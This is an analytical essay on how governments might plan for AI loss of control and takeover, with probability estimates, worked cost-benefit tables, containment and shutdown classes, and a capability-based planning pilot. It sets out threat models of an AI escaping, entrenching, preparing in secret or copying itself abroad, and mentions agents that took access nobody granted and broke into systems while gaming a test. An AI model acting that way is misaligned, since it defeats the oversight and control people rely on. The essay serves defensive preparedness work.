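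Experts haven't agreed on even a rough probability for loss of control, which is a broader event than the extreme case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report, which found that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible and others considered it likely. A third group thought the likelihood was modest but the potential damage was serious enough to deserve attention. Some of the incidents of 2026 would count as loss of control under the loosest definitions, so an estimate based on one of those definitions could correctly be 100% without helping to estimate the probability of the extreme case.

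### When highly capable AI might arrive

Forecasts of AI progress bear most directly on the first condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

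Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050 gives about 0.4, which matches the central input in the first table only by coincidence. Medians from different questions can't strictly be multiplied this way, and AGI at the 90th percentile is still some way short of a superintelligence.

Other forecasters expect general AI sooner. As of February 2026, nearly 2,000 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The median forecast was 50 years away as recently as 2020, although the forecast date moved two years later during the year before February 2026. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of AGI too strict for including robotics, and too lax for leaving out the ability to carry out long projects or produce new scientific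 ideas.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves the forecasters' expected dates slightly earlier. It deals with an even narrower milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An AI could reach that point without being able to run a power station or persuade people.

Few surveys have asked about superintelligence itself. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one that did, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence within another 30 years. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, a 30-year gap would put superintelligence well after 2050. If AI takes over most AI research first, the gap could be months. A planner who enters 0.4 for the first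 condition is implicitly making an assumption about that gap.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

At best, a planner can use these estimates to judge the order of magnitude, such as whether the extreme case is nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. Even that is optimistic, because the illustrative sets alone range from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 8. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 1.8% from 3%.

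The answer also depends on how the planner combines opinions. The ordinary average of the optimist's and pessimist's results is 6.3%. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which a single high answer affects much less, is 0.6%. Both are legitimate summaries, but they differ by a factor of ten. If an official risk register includes only risks above a minimum likelihood, that choice could decide whether the extreme case is listed.

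Asking more experts would not solve this, because it would give a more precise average of opinions that still conflicted. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. It also notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Both men have followed the subject for years, so more reading is unlikely to bring their estimates together. Participants in the tournament had four months and a reason to persuade one another, but their estimates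 hardly changed.

A plan therefore has to work despite the disagreement. The planner can keep a low estimate and a high one, record which condition accounts for most of the difference, and test every spending decision against both. If a measure is worth its cost at both 0.03% and 12.6%, the planner can fund it without settling the disagreement.

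## Deciding how much planning it deserves

A planner can value a measure by the loss it would avert on average. For any one scenario:

value = probability × loss × share of the loss averted

The planner adds up a measure's value across all the scenarios where it helps, and compares measures with different costs by their value per dollar.

The share of harm that planning would avert is easy to forget, because risk registers usually plot only likelihood against impact. Even a likely or terrible scenario deserves little planning if planning would change nothing. A water company can do almost nothing about a nuclear war, so it should spend its money on burst pipes, even though the war would be far worse.

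### Three measures of equal cost

Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures. Backup systems, such as generators and stored water, keep essential services going. Last-resort response means having plans and equipment to retake infrastructure that an AI has seized. Prevention makes it harder for an AI to gain irreversible control.

The government considers two scenarios up to 2050. A severe outage has a probability of 0.2, and its loss is set at 1. The extreme case has a loss of 1,000 and a probability of either 0.018 (the central result from the previous section) or 0.0003 (the optimistic result). As before, every number is illustrative.

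| Measure | Share of outage loss averted | Share of extreme loss averted | Value at 0.018 | Value at 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | 30% | 0.1% | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| Last-resort response | 0% | 0.2% | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Prevention | 1% | 2% | 0.362 | 0.008 |

For prevention at the central estimate, the sum is (0.2 × 1 × 0.01) + (0.018 × 1,000 × 0.02), or 0.002 + 0.36.

Prevention is worth more than backup systems if the probability of the extreme case is above about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. It is worth more than four times as much at a probability of 1.8%, but backup systems are worth over seven times as much as prevention if the probability is only 0.03%. Two planners who put the probability at 2% and 10% don't need to settle their disagreement, since both should choose prevention. Last-resort response is never the best option, and it is worth more than backup systems only if the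 probability exceeds 6%.

Now suppose the loss in the extreme case is one million, perhaps because the planner counts the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries. At a probability of 0.018, prevention is worth 360, last-resort response 36 and backup systems 18. At 0.0003, they are worth 6, 0.6 and 0.36. Prevention comes first at both estimates, and backup systems come last even though they are the only measure that does much about ordinary outages. Prevention stays ahead of backup systems unless the probability is below about 1 in 330,000. A planner with a low estimate therefore has to decide how bad the extreme case would be before choosing between these measures, which is partly a moral question.

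### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The gap between 0.018 and 0.0003 reflects deep uncertainty, a state in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without deciding who is right. For each estimate, the planner works out how far each measure falls short of the best one. This shortfall is the measure's regret. The planner then picks the measure whose largest regret is smallest. With a loss of 1,000, the regrets are:

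| Measure | Regret at 0.018 | Regret at 0.0003 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | 0.284 | 0 | 0.284 |
| Last-resort response | 0.326 | 0.060 | 0.326 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The planner picks prevention because a government that wrongly neglects it loses much more than one that wrongly buys it. If the loss is one million, prevention is the best choice under both estimates, so its regret is zero.

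If the government can divide its money, and each measure's value is proportional to the spending on it, putting about 84% into prevention and 16% into backup systems lowers the largest regret further, to 0.044. A planner who instead averaged the two estimates, weighted by confidence, would put everything into prevention unless they were more than 84% confident in the low one.

Minimax regret gives every estimate on the list full weight, even if few people believe it. Adding the pessimistic estimate of 0.126 raises prevention's share of the money from 84% to 98%. The rule is useful for showing which mistake would be worse, but anyone can get the answer they want by choosing which estimates to include.

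### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Multiplying probability by loss can justify spending any budget on an absurdly unlikely scenario, because a large enough imagined loss gives it a higher expected loss than any real disaster. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion has an expected loss of 1,000. By comparison, the extreme case has an expected loss of only 18, using the central estimate of its probability and a loss of 1,000, and the outage has an expected loss of 0.2.

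Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which credits the idea to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, describes someone who demands money and threatens an astronomical punishment. The victim is almost sure the threat is empty but pays anyway, because even a 10⁻¹² probability that it is real makes the expected punishment larger than the payment.

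Serious arguments can rest on a small probability of an enormous payoff. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's reasoning that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If there is even a 1% chance that he is right, a minute reduction in the risk of extinction is worth many times more than a billion lives. A government that reasoned this way would value a backup generator only for its effect on that risk.

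Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would stop the mugger, but nobody knows where to put the cut-off. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) faces the same problem in choices between ethical theories. It defines a rule as fanatical if a theory that the decision-maker thinks unlikely can dictate the choice, but it doesn't specify how unlikely the theory must be. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, a planner would consider the extreme case if its probability were 0.018 but ignore it if its probability were 0.0003. A planner could also ignore a 0.9% risk by splitting it into ten scenarios of 0.09% each, since each would fall below the cut-off.

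*Exceeding Expectations* proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it is at least as likely to do that well or better, and for some level it is more likely to. Prevention dominates last-resort response in the worked example because it does better in both scenarios. Neither prevention nor backup systems dominates the other, because backup systems do better in an outage and prevention does better in the extreme case. Taken alone, the rule would let the government choose either. This protects the government from the mugger but doesn't answer its main question.

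The objection is weak at a probability of 1.8%, since people insure their houses against less likely fires. It is much stronger at a probability of 0.03% and a loss of one million, because nearly all of the value of prevention then comes from an estimated loss that nobody can check. A government can guard against this by capping the estimated loss at a figure its citizens would accept, or by limiting how much of the budget may depend on the extreme case alone. Both limits are arbitrary, but a legislature can debate them openly.

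### Guessing the share averted

The share of the loss that each measure averts is also a guess. At a probability of 0.018 and a loss of 1,000, prevention beats backup systems only if it averts more than about 0.4% of the extreme loss. The example assumed 2%, but no experiment could rule out 0.2%. At a probability of 0.0003, prevention would have to avert about 19%, which seems far too much to expect of one measure.

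A planner can make the guess easier to examine by asking what would have to happen for it to be true. Suppose a takeover that people could eventually reverse would cause a loss of 200 instead of 1,000. If prevention turned one irreversible takeover in forty into a reversible one, it would avert an average loss of 20 (1/40 × 800), or 2% of the extreme loss of 1,000. Engineers can't measure the one-in-forty fraction either, but they can discuss which kinds of takeover a particular shut-off would make reversible.

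### Would any plan be futile?

A superintelligence that had defeated every restraint would presumably defeat the response plan too. Some people conclude that planning for the extreme case is pointless, which amounts to assuming that a plan would avert none of the harm. Gruetzemacher associates this assumption with Yudkowsky and Soares, and thinks it explains why so little work exists on managing an AI that has already escaped control.

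Where control would be impossible to regain, he relies on work done beforehand. Where regaining it would be extremely costly, people also need a plan to contain the AI, so that it can't operate freely, and then to neutralise it before they restore services. If they reconnect the networks too early, they will have to contain the AI again.

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of containment. One kind, the circuit-breaker, suits accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast or people depend on them too heavily. Circuit-breakers act automatically and reset quickly, as when a stock exchange halts trading during a crash or a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should disconnect the system.

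Escalation suits an adversarial AI, one that deliberately works against human control. Officials authorise each step, and more drastic steps require higher authority. Each step stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. He divides both kinds of containment into three classes.

| Class | Escalation against an adversarial AI | Circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control |
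|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of another AI against the first | Automatic kill switches, sealed-off environments, compulsory human checks |
| 1: substantial restriction | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, international action | Emergency orders from regulators, division of the national network, controls on computing power |
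| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

He considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for class 2, because a false alarm could do catastrophic damage. They might still make sense with extremely high thresholds, in case an AI had left people unable to contain it themselves.

Gruetzemacher chooses a class based on how capable the AI is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A capable AI that has just escaped is briefly vulnerable before it establishes itself elsewhere. A swarm of simpler agents is hard to remove because it is so widespread. An AI that is both capable and entrenched is the worst case. For accidents, he replaces capability with how fast the accident unfolds, so a sudden cascade of failures calls for different measures from a slow loss of human skills.

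### When to pull the plug

Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should use a class of containment once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would. The principle is sensible, but damage so far is a poor measure of the threat from an agent that prepares quietly, so the planner should use expected damage instead.

Suppose a national shutdown would do as much harm as 50 severe outages and has an even chance of preventing the extreme case, which would do as much harm as 1,000. Officials see suspicious activity but are not sure what it is. The shutdown is worth ordering if the probability that they face the extreme case, multiplied by 0.5 and by 1,000, exceeds 50, so they need to be more than 10% sure. If hospitals, water companies and food distributors had prepared well enough to halve the harm from the shutdown, the threshold would fall to 5%.

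One of Gruetzemacher's two forms of resilience is meant to make containment survivable, because leaders who know that the country can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one in time. He thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although no government has acted on their work. He also gives priority to medicines and power.

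Gruetzemacher's other form of resilience keeps recovery possible however capable the AI becomes. He wants experts to list everything that must remain true for people to regain control, and then to secure each item. The shut-offs and authorisation systems described in the first section are examples. He would add monitoring of equipment that could make engineered pathogens, since an AI might use them to gain a decisive advantage. The list would need constant revision, and he admits it is unclear which organisation could manage it. He also hopes both forms of resilience would deter an AI, because an AI that expected effective containment would be less certain that a takeover would succeed.

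The framework only partly answers the claim that every plan is futile. Its examples assume that systems that are secure today would also withstand a superintelligence, but people who call planning futile deny this. It also leaves out detection and verification, so officials choosing between resetting a system and keeping it off may not know whether they face an accident or an adversary. Still, the futility argument holds only if the share averted is exactly zero. If engineers have even a small chance of keeping some takeovers reversible, prevention has some value, which the planner can compare with its cost.

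### Assuming the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that national security leaders seldom get to choose their crises. The September 11 attacks overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, revolutions in the Arab world pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of a stable relationship with Moscow. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but failed to plan for the most difficult forms the events might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt their strategies to AI whether or not they expect rapid progress.

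Their advice is milder than their title suggests. They ask for preparation and practical steps now, but do not say that the worst is likely. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, likewise expect advanced AI to transform economies and armed forces whether or not any company crosses a clear threshold to human-level intelligence.

The historical examples support readiness for surprise but give little guidance on how much to spend on it. Chorev and Predd chose crises that happened, and for each one there were other feared crises that never came. Every government in their examples survived to revise its strategy, which would not be true in the extreme case. A planner who literally assumed the worst would put everything into preventing it, even if its probability were one in a trillion.

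In RAND's interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre thinks a sensible strategy should not concentrate too heavily on any one of the five national security problems he and Predd identified. For example, an American crash programme to build general AI first might provoke China into racing, while a moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let another country get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

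### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to the whole calculation because, as they argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, and a policy meant to reduce the danger may increase it.

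"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe caused by an AI acting against its users' intentions a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might show this. It compares this risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

This is a good reason to fund research. In the worked example, with a loss of 1,000, a planner who thought the estimates 0.018 and 0.0003 equally likely to be right would choose prevention and expect a value of about 0.185. If research could identify the right estimate before the government spent the money, the expected value would rise to 0.211. Perfect research would add up to about 0.026, a seventh of the expected value of prevention, and real research would add somewhat less.

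Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They put resilience first and identify three groups of no-regret measures, which help in many scenarios and do serious harm in none:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press;
- building knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research and hiring technical staff;
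- defending against known risks, with early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Another group of measures, including releasing AI models openly and encouraging competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

The warning about false precision is justified, but a government that refuses to write down a probability still acts as if it had one. Given the shares in the worked example and a loss of 1,000, a government that buys only backup systems acts as if the extreme case had a probability below 0.3%. Even a no-regret measure uses money that could have done more good elsewhere.

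Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, a large omission for anyone planning to protect infrastructure. They expect an AI to have to prove itself in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, but the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 took access that nobody had given them.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, argues that AI's similarity to earlier technologies does not follow from its effects arriving gradually. Yet it suggests that the original paper's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. If AI is unusually powerful, it is even more important not to slow down the development of defences. People who disagree about the nature of AI can therefore agree to fund many of the same protections.

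The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why governments may have to pay for much of this. Developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, so they have little incentive to invest in resilience, and known investments remain small compared with the possible harm. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) goes further, recommending that governments make resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so strongly about the future.

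### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) is mainly about war between states. If each side believes that the first to build general AI will dominate the world, fear of losing the race could start a conflict before anyone has won. The strategy is inspired by the Cold War, when a country that could ride out a nuclear attack and still retaliate had less reason to strike first in a panic.

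They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's 2026 podcast *AGI Rideout*, Mueller says that most of the argument applies to any sufficiently advanced AI, even if it is not a single general system.

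This seems a good strategy against an attack directed by humans with AI, because a rival gains less from attacking a country that can withstand it. Its value in the extreme case is less clear. Data centres with their own power supply and several network connections would be more likely to survive an enemy attack, but they would also be harder for their own government to switch off. A planner who adopts the strategy should insist that people keep a physical means of disconnecting any system that is hardened.

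### Safeguards that create other dangers

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, that protection against one AI disaster can make another more likely. For example, some dangers seem to call for tighter control, such as restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies. But this could help a small group take power, because the public, the press and the courts would have much weaker tools for watching that group. Barak wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

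To include this danger in the worked example, suppose there is a 5% chance that a small group will use AI to seize power in the country, with a loss of 100 and so an expected loss of 5. If prevention relied on centralised control and raised that chance by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%, it would add 0.5 to the expected loss. That is more than the 0.362 that prevention was worth, so the government would do better to buy nothing. The break-even point is a relative increase of about 7%. A manual shut-off at a power station would probably stay well below that, but a national agency with sole access to the best AI might not.

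Barak guesses that if the transition to general AI goes badly, the cause will be a combination of problems rather than a single event. In one of his scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack. The government panics and restricts new models to national security and AI research. China starts a secret programme in response, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. None of these steps requires an AI that wants power. This is only a story, but it shows how a planner who considered only the extreme case might recommend the restrictions that start the race.

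Barak also lists measures he expects to help in most cases, including better technical safety, stronger cybersecurity, laws against using AI to seize power, and access to good AI for the bodies that oversee government. These overlap heavily with Narayanan and Kapoor's no-regret measures, although he takes the possibility of catastrophic loss of control more seriously than they do.

In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) suggests treating catastrophic and irreversible risk as a limit instead of one consideration among many. Leaders could make trade-offs in their own country's interest only among strategies that stayed within the limit. This would prevent a government from accepting a permanent catastrophe in exchange for cheaper electricity, but governments would still have to choose a number. Suppose the limit is 1%. At the central estimate, even if prevention reduced the risk by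 2%, the probability would fall only from 1.8% to 1.76%, so none of the three measures would meet the limit. At the optimistic estimate, doing nothing would meet it.

Cibralic's idea works better as a ban on particular actions that make recovery impossible. Even without agreement on the probability of a takeover, a regulator could forbid utilities from removing a power station's last manual control, however much money that would save.

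### Paying for analysis before equipment

Planning is much cheaper than building. If a severe outage costs $10 billion, and the extreme case would cost 1,000 times as much, the extreme case has an expected cost of $3 billion even at a probability of 0.0003. A $3 million study would pay for itself by averting a thousandth of that cost, while a $1 billion construction programme would have to avert a third. A government that believes only the low estimate can therefore justify a small permanent team and a pilot study of the capabilities each scenario requires. It would need much better evidence before building anything useful only in the extreme case.

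## Building a set of scenarios and working out what each requires

A government that has agreed to pay for analysis before equipment must then choose which scenarios to analyse. Governments usually start with a national risk register, a list of dangers that officials rank by likelihood and impact. Britain publishes enough about its register to show where this method fails in the extreme case.

### How Britain ranks its risks

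The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of Britain's classified National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes, and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Officials judge the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, but of attacks over the next two, because attackers change faster.

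Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, object that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Both limits appear in an undated Cabinet Office document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, but the two-year limit is partly out of date. The 2022 assessment used five years for accidents and natural hazards, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The 2026 guide mentions no minimum likelihood, and its lowest band covers anything under 0.2%.

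The old minimum would probably not have excluded the extreme case anyway. The optimistic estimate of 0.0003, spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050, comes to about 1 in 80,000 a year, just high enough to qualify. The central estimate of 0.018, spread the same way, comes to nearly 0.4% over five years, enough for the second-lowest band. The time limit is the bigger obstacle, because few people would spread the probability evenly. A planner who thinks nobody could build a superintelligence before 2035 should give the extreme case a probability of zero in every edition until about 2030. Once the case qualified, the government might have only five years left to train grid engineers and install manual shut-offs.

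Other parts of the method also fit badly. The impact scale stops at 5, so a national power cut that engineers can repair and a permanent takeover of the grid would get the same score. The older document lets officials set a risk aside if they have too little evidence to assess it, or if its impact resembles that of a more likely risk. It also scores only single events, but a takeover could hit power, water and telephones together.

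Officials assess an attack by combining the attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability. An agent that breaks into a control system while trying to score well on a test is not a saboteur, but it is not a natural hazard like a storm either. This makes even the choice between a two-year and a five-year assessment period awkward.

### AI as a chronic risk

The British government mostly avoids these difficulties by keeping AI off its main risk register. It distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over years. It counts AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) accompanies the register and covers 26 such risks.

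In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The guide to the July edition still classes AI that way. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so the guide's account of recent changes presents AI mainly as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier.

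Gradual dependence on AI can fairly be called a "chronic" risk, since it takes years and calls for changes in policy. The term fits poorly when agents are spreading across machines or the grid is under attack, because officials may have only hours to act. The Cabinet Office wrote in its notes to the 2023 register that AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks.

### What went wrong with influenza

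Britain's pandemic planning shows that a government can rank a danger correctly and still prepare badly for it. Mengesha and colleagues write that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) confirms that officials had based their worst case on influenza. Officials have since widened it to cover all five routes of transmission.

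In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Arbuthnot recalled the director of civil contingencies telling a committee that other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a gold standard. But another member of the committee complained in the same debate that the government had rarely looked more than two years ahead and that its system was biased against unlikely but severe risks. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, also warned that Britain was probably badly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

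Officials needed to plan for more than one kind of pandemic. A better estimate of the probability of a pandemic would not have helped much, since pandemics were already the top priority. Governments could easily make the same mistake with AI. A government that plans only for a rogue agent in a data centre might buy excellent shut-offs for data centres but have no defence against copies of the agent running on thousands of badly secured office computers.

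The government is reviewing its method so that it can consider several scenarios for a single risk, and expects to make changes from 2027. It also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which checks 23 kinds of emergency response. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results. But the assessment measures the country against the official worst cases, so if none of them involves an AI that resists shutdown, a department can pass without being able to stop such an AI.

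### Planning by capability

Capability-based planning asks what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, rather than which scenario is likeliest. Armed forces and disaster agencies already use it. Applied to AI, it has five steps:

1. Choose a few axes, which are ways in which the scenarios can differ. Each has two values, such as intended or unintended.
2. Write at least one scenario for every combination of values. Three axes give 2³, or eight, combinations.
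3. List what a government might need to do, as an action and a target. "Disconnect data centres" is one capability and "inspect data centres" is another.
4. Rate every capability against every scenario.
5. Apply a decision rule, such as minimax regret, to turn the ratings into priorities.

The second step keeps planners from focusing too narrowly on the threats that already preoccupy them. In the mid-2000s, the United States wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and derived a long list of capabilities from them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list, and that the same scenarios continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

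A planner could treat each of the four conditions of the extreme case as either met or unmet, which would give 16 combinations. One that a planner starting from a list of famous scenarios might miss is a perfectly obedient superintelligence that runs the infrastructure so thoroughly that the country can never do without it. Shut-offs would be no more useful there than in the case of gradual dependence, and the government would need people who could still run the equipment, or a second system that could.

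The planner can delete combinations that contradict themselves, but deleting those that merely look unlikely would bring back the forecasting problem the method is meant to avoid.

### The August 2026 pilot

Mengesha and colleagues, who worked in a programme run by the organisation Arcadia Impact, tried out the whole procedure on a small scale. They chose four classes of threat and gave each one three axes:

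| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentrated or diffuse | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has repeatedly improved itself, or not |
| Concentration of power | Intended or not | Legitimate or not | AI acts alone, or a human approves |
| AI and biology | Intended or not | Legitimate or not | Concentrated or diffuse |
| AI and cyber attacks | Intended or not | Concentrated or diffuse | AI acts alone, or a human approves |

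"Concentrated" means that few people or places have the AI, and "legitimate" means that whoever uses it has permission to use it that way. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe, rating severity as national, global catastrophic or existential. The design calls for 32 scenarios, although the paper mostly uses 28 and counts 29 in one comparison.

The team then listed 65 capabilities and devised five ratings for them.

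| Rating | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no; if no, the rest stay blank |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, for want of a substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Negligible, partial or major |
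| Externalities | How much harm would using it do? | Low, significant or severe |

A capability has low externalities if its only downsides are the money and effort it takes. Its externalities are severe if the harm lasts for years after the government stops using it, or falls on people who were in little danger to begin with.

Suppose a rater considers running the power grid by hand in the gradual dependence case. The capability is applicable and necessary, and it would have a major effect with little harm to anyone else, but it is not deployable because nobody can train grid engineers in a week. If the rater then considers disconnecting data centres in the extreme case, the first three answers might be the same, but the externalities would be severe because hospitals and banks use data centres too. The rater would also have to guess how effective disconnection would be. A rater who thinks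 a superintelligence would already have copied itself abroad would choose "negligible", and the capability would then fail nearly every decision rule.

The team split each scenario into a series of moments, and raters judged effectiveness at the first moment when three things were true: the need existed, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. This works well for a visible emergency, but an agent that prepares in secret may take control before a government knows it should act. The rating then depends heavily on what the rater assumes about detection.

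### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It warns that the numbers are illustrative and that it does not hold strongly to the results.

A no-regret rule counts the scenarios where a capability helps at least partly without doing severe harm. Getting government institutions to act and organising joint action between countries ranked highest under this rule and most of the others. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start on coordination before its ministers had decided how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. Research from Chatham House, a British think tank, found that governments built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the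 WannaCry attack and COVID-19, when it would have been better to have them beforehand.

Coordination may lead partly because the team worded it so broadly. Getting institutions to act is relevant to almost any emergency but seldom resolves one. When the team counted only capabilities with a major effect, coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems where people are already using them qualified in 32%, the most of any capability.

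In the pilot, global-catastrophic scenarios required nine of the 13 capabilities. Existential scenarios added the other four, all forms of containment directed at computing power, AI models, systems in use and infrastructure. This suggests that a government preparing for global catastrophes would build most of what it needs for existential ones.

The headline result warrants caution. Nobody rated the other 52 capabilities, and some of them might also matter only in the worst scenarios. The team also had not rated the severity of its cyber scenarios, which required three of the four kinds of containment. On the paper's count of 28 scenarios, 32% is nine, but only seven were existential. At least some of the need for containment therefore seems to come from less severe or unrated scenarios, which would make containment easier to justify than the result implies.

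The classes differed more in how much a government could improvise:

| Threat class | Needed but impossible to improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| AI and biology | 38% |
| AI and cyber attacks | 36% |

The percentages refer to pairings of a capability with a scenario. The lower figures for biology and cyber attacks make sense, since most countries already have health agencies and computer-security teams, whereas no agency has long experience of taking infrastructure back from an AI.

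Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only part of the set may effectively have nothing. If each of 12 capabilities had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time. Each would need about a 94% chance for all 12 to work half the time.

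That conclusion depends on the yes-or-no form of the rating. A rater has to call a capability necessary or unnecessary, and can't record that losing it would make the response slower or deadlier without making it fail. Many capabilities probably fall in between. For example, a government that could contain an AI in most of its data centres would be better off than one that could contain it in none. A planner should still test capabilities together, because a team that can disconnect a data centre within minutes is of little use if nobody has the authority to give the order.

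Scenarios within one class differed about as much as the classes did, so labels such as "cyber" may be a poor guide to what a government needs. None of the listed capabilities was indispensable in one scenario, a race to build artificial general intelligence. Either the list is missing a capability or an emergency response is the wrong way to deal with that problem.

### What a larger study would have to fix

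Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means filling 1,820 cells. Each cell holds up to five ratings and needs several raters, so experts' time is the main constraint. The team tried using language models as extra raters and says they first need to be checked against human experts. When planning against an AI that may deceive people, it would be unwise to let AI ratings decide anything important.

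The four people who rated the capabilities also built the scenarios, so the same assumptions may affect both. Another team could choose different axes and find different gaps. Weighting every scenario equally does not solve this, because a planner who writes three scenarios about power cuts and one about forged messages in effect gives power cuts three times the weight of forged messages.

The ratings also assume a hypothetical competent government. They show what a country would need, but finding out what it has requires a separate audit. For example, a country that hosts many large data centres can cut off computing power far more easily than one that rents it from abroad. The method also does not establish when a government should spend the money.

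### Do published scenario sets include the extreme case?

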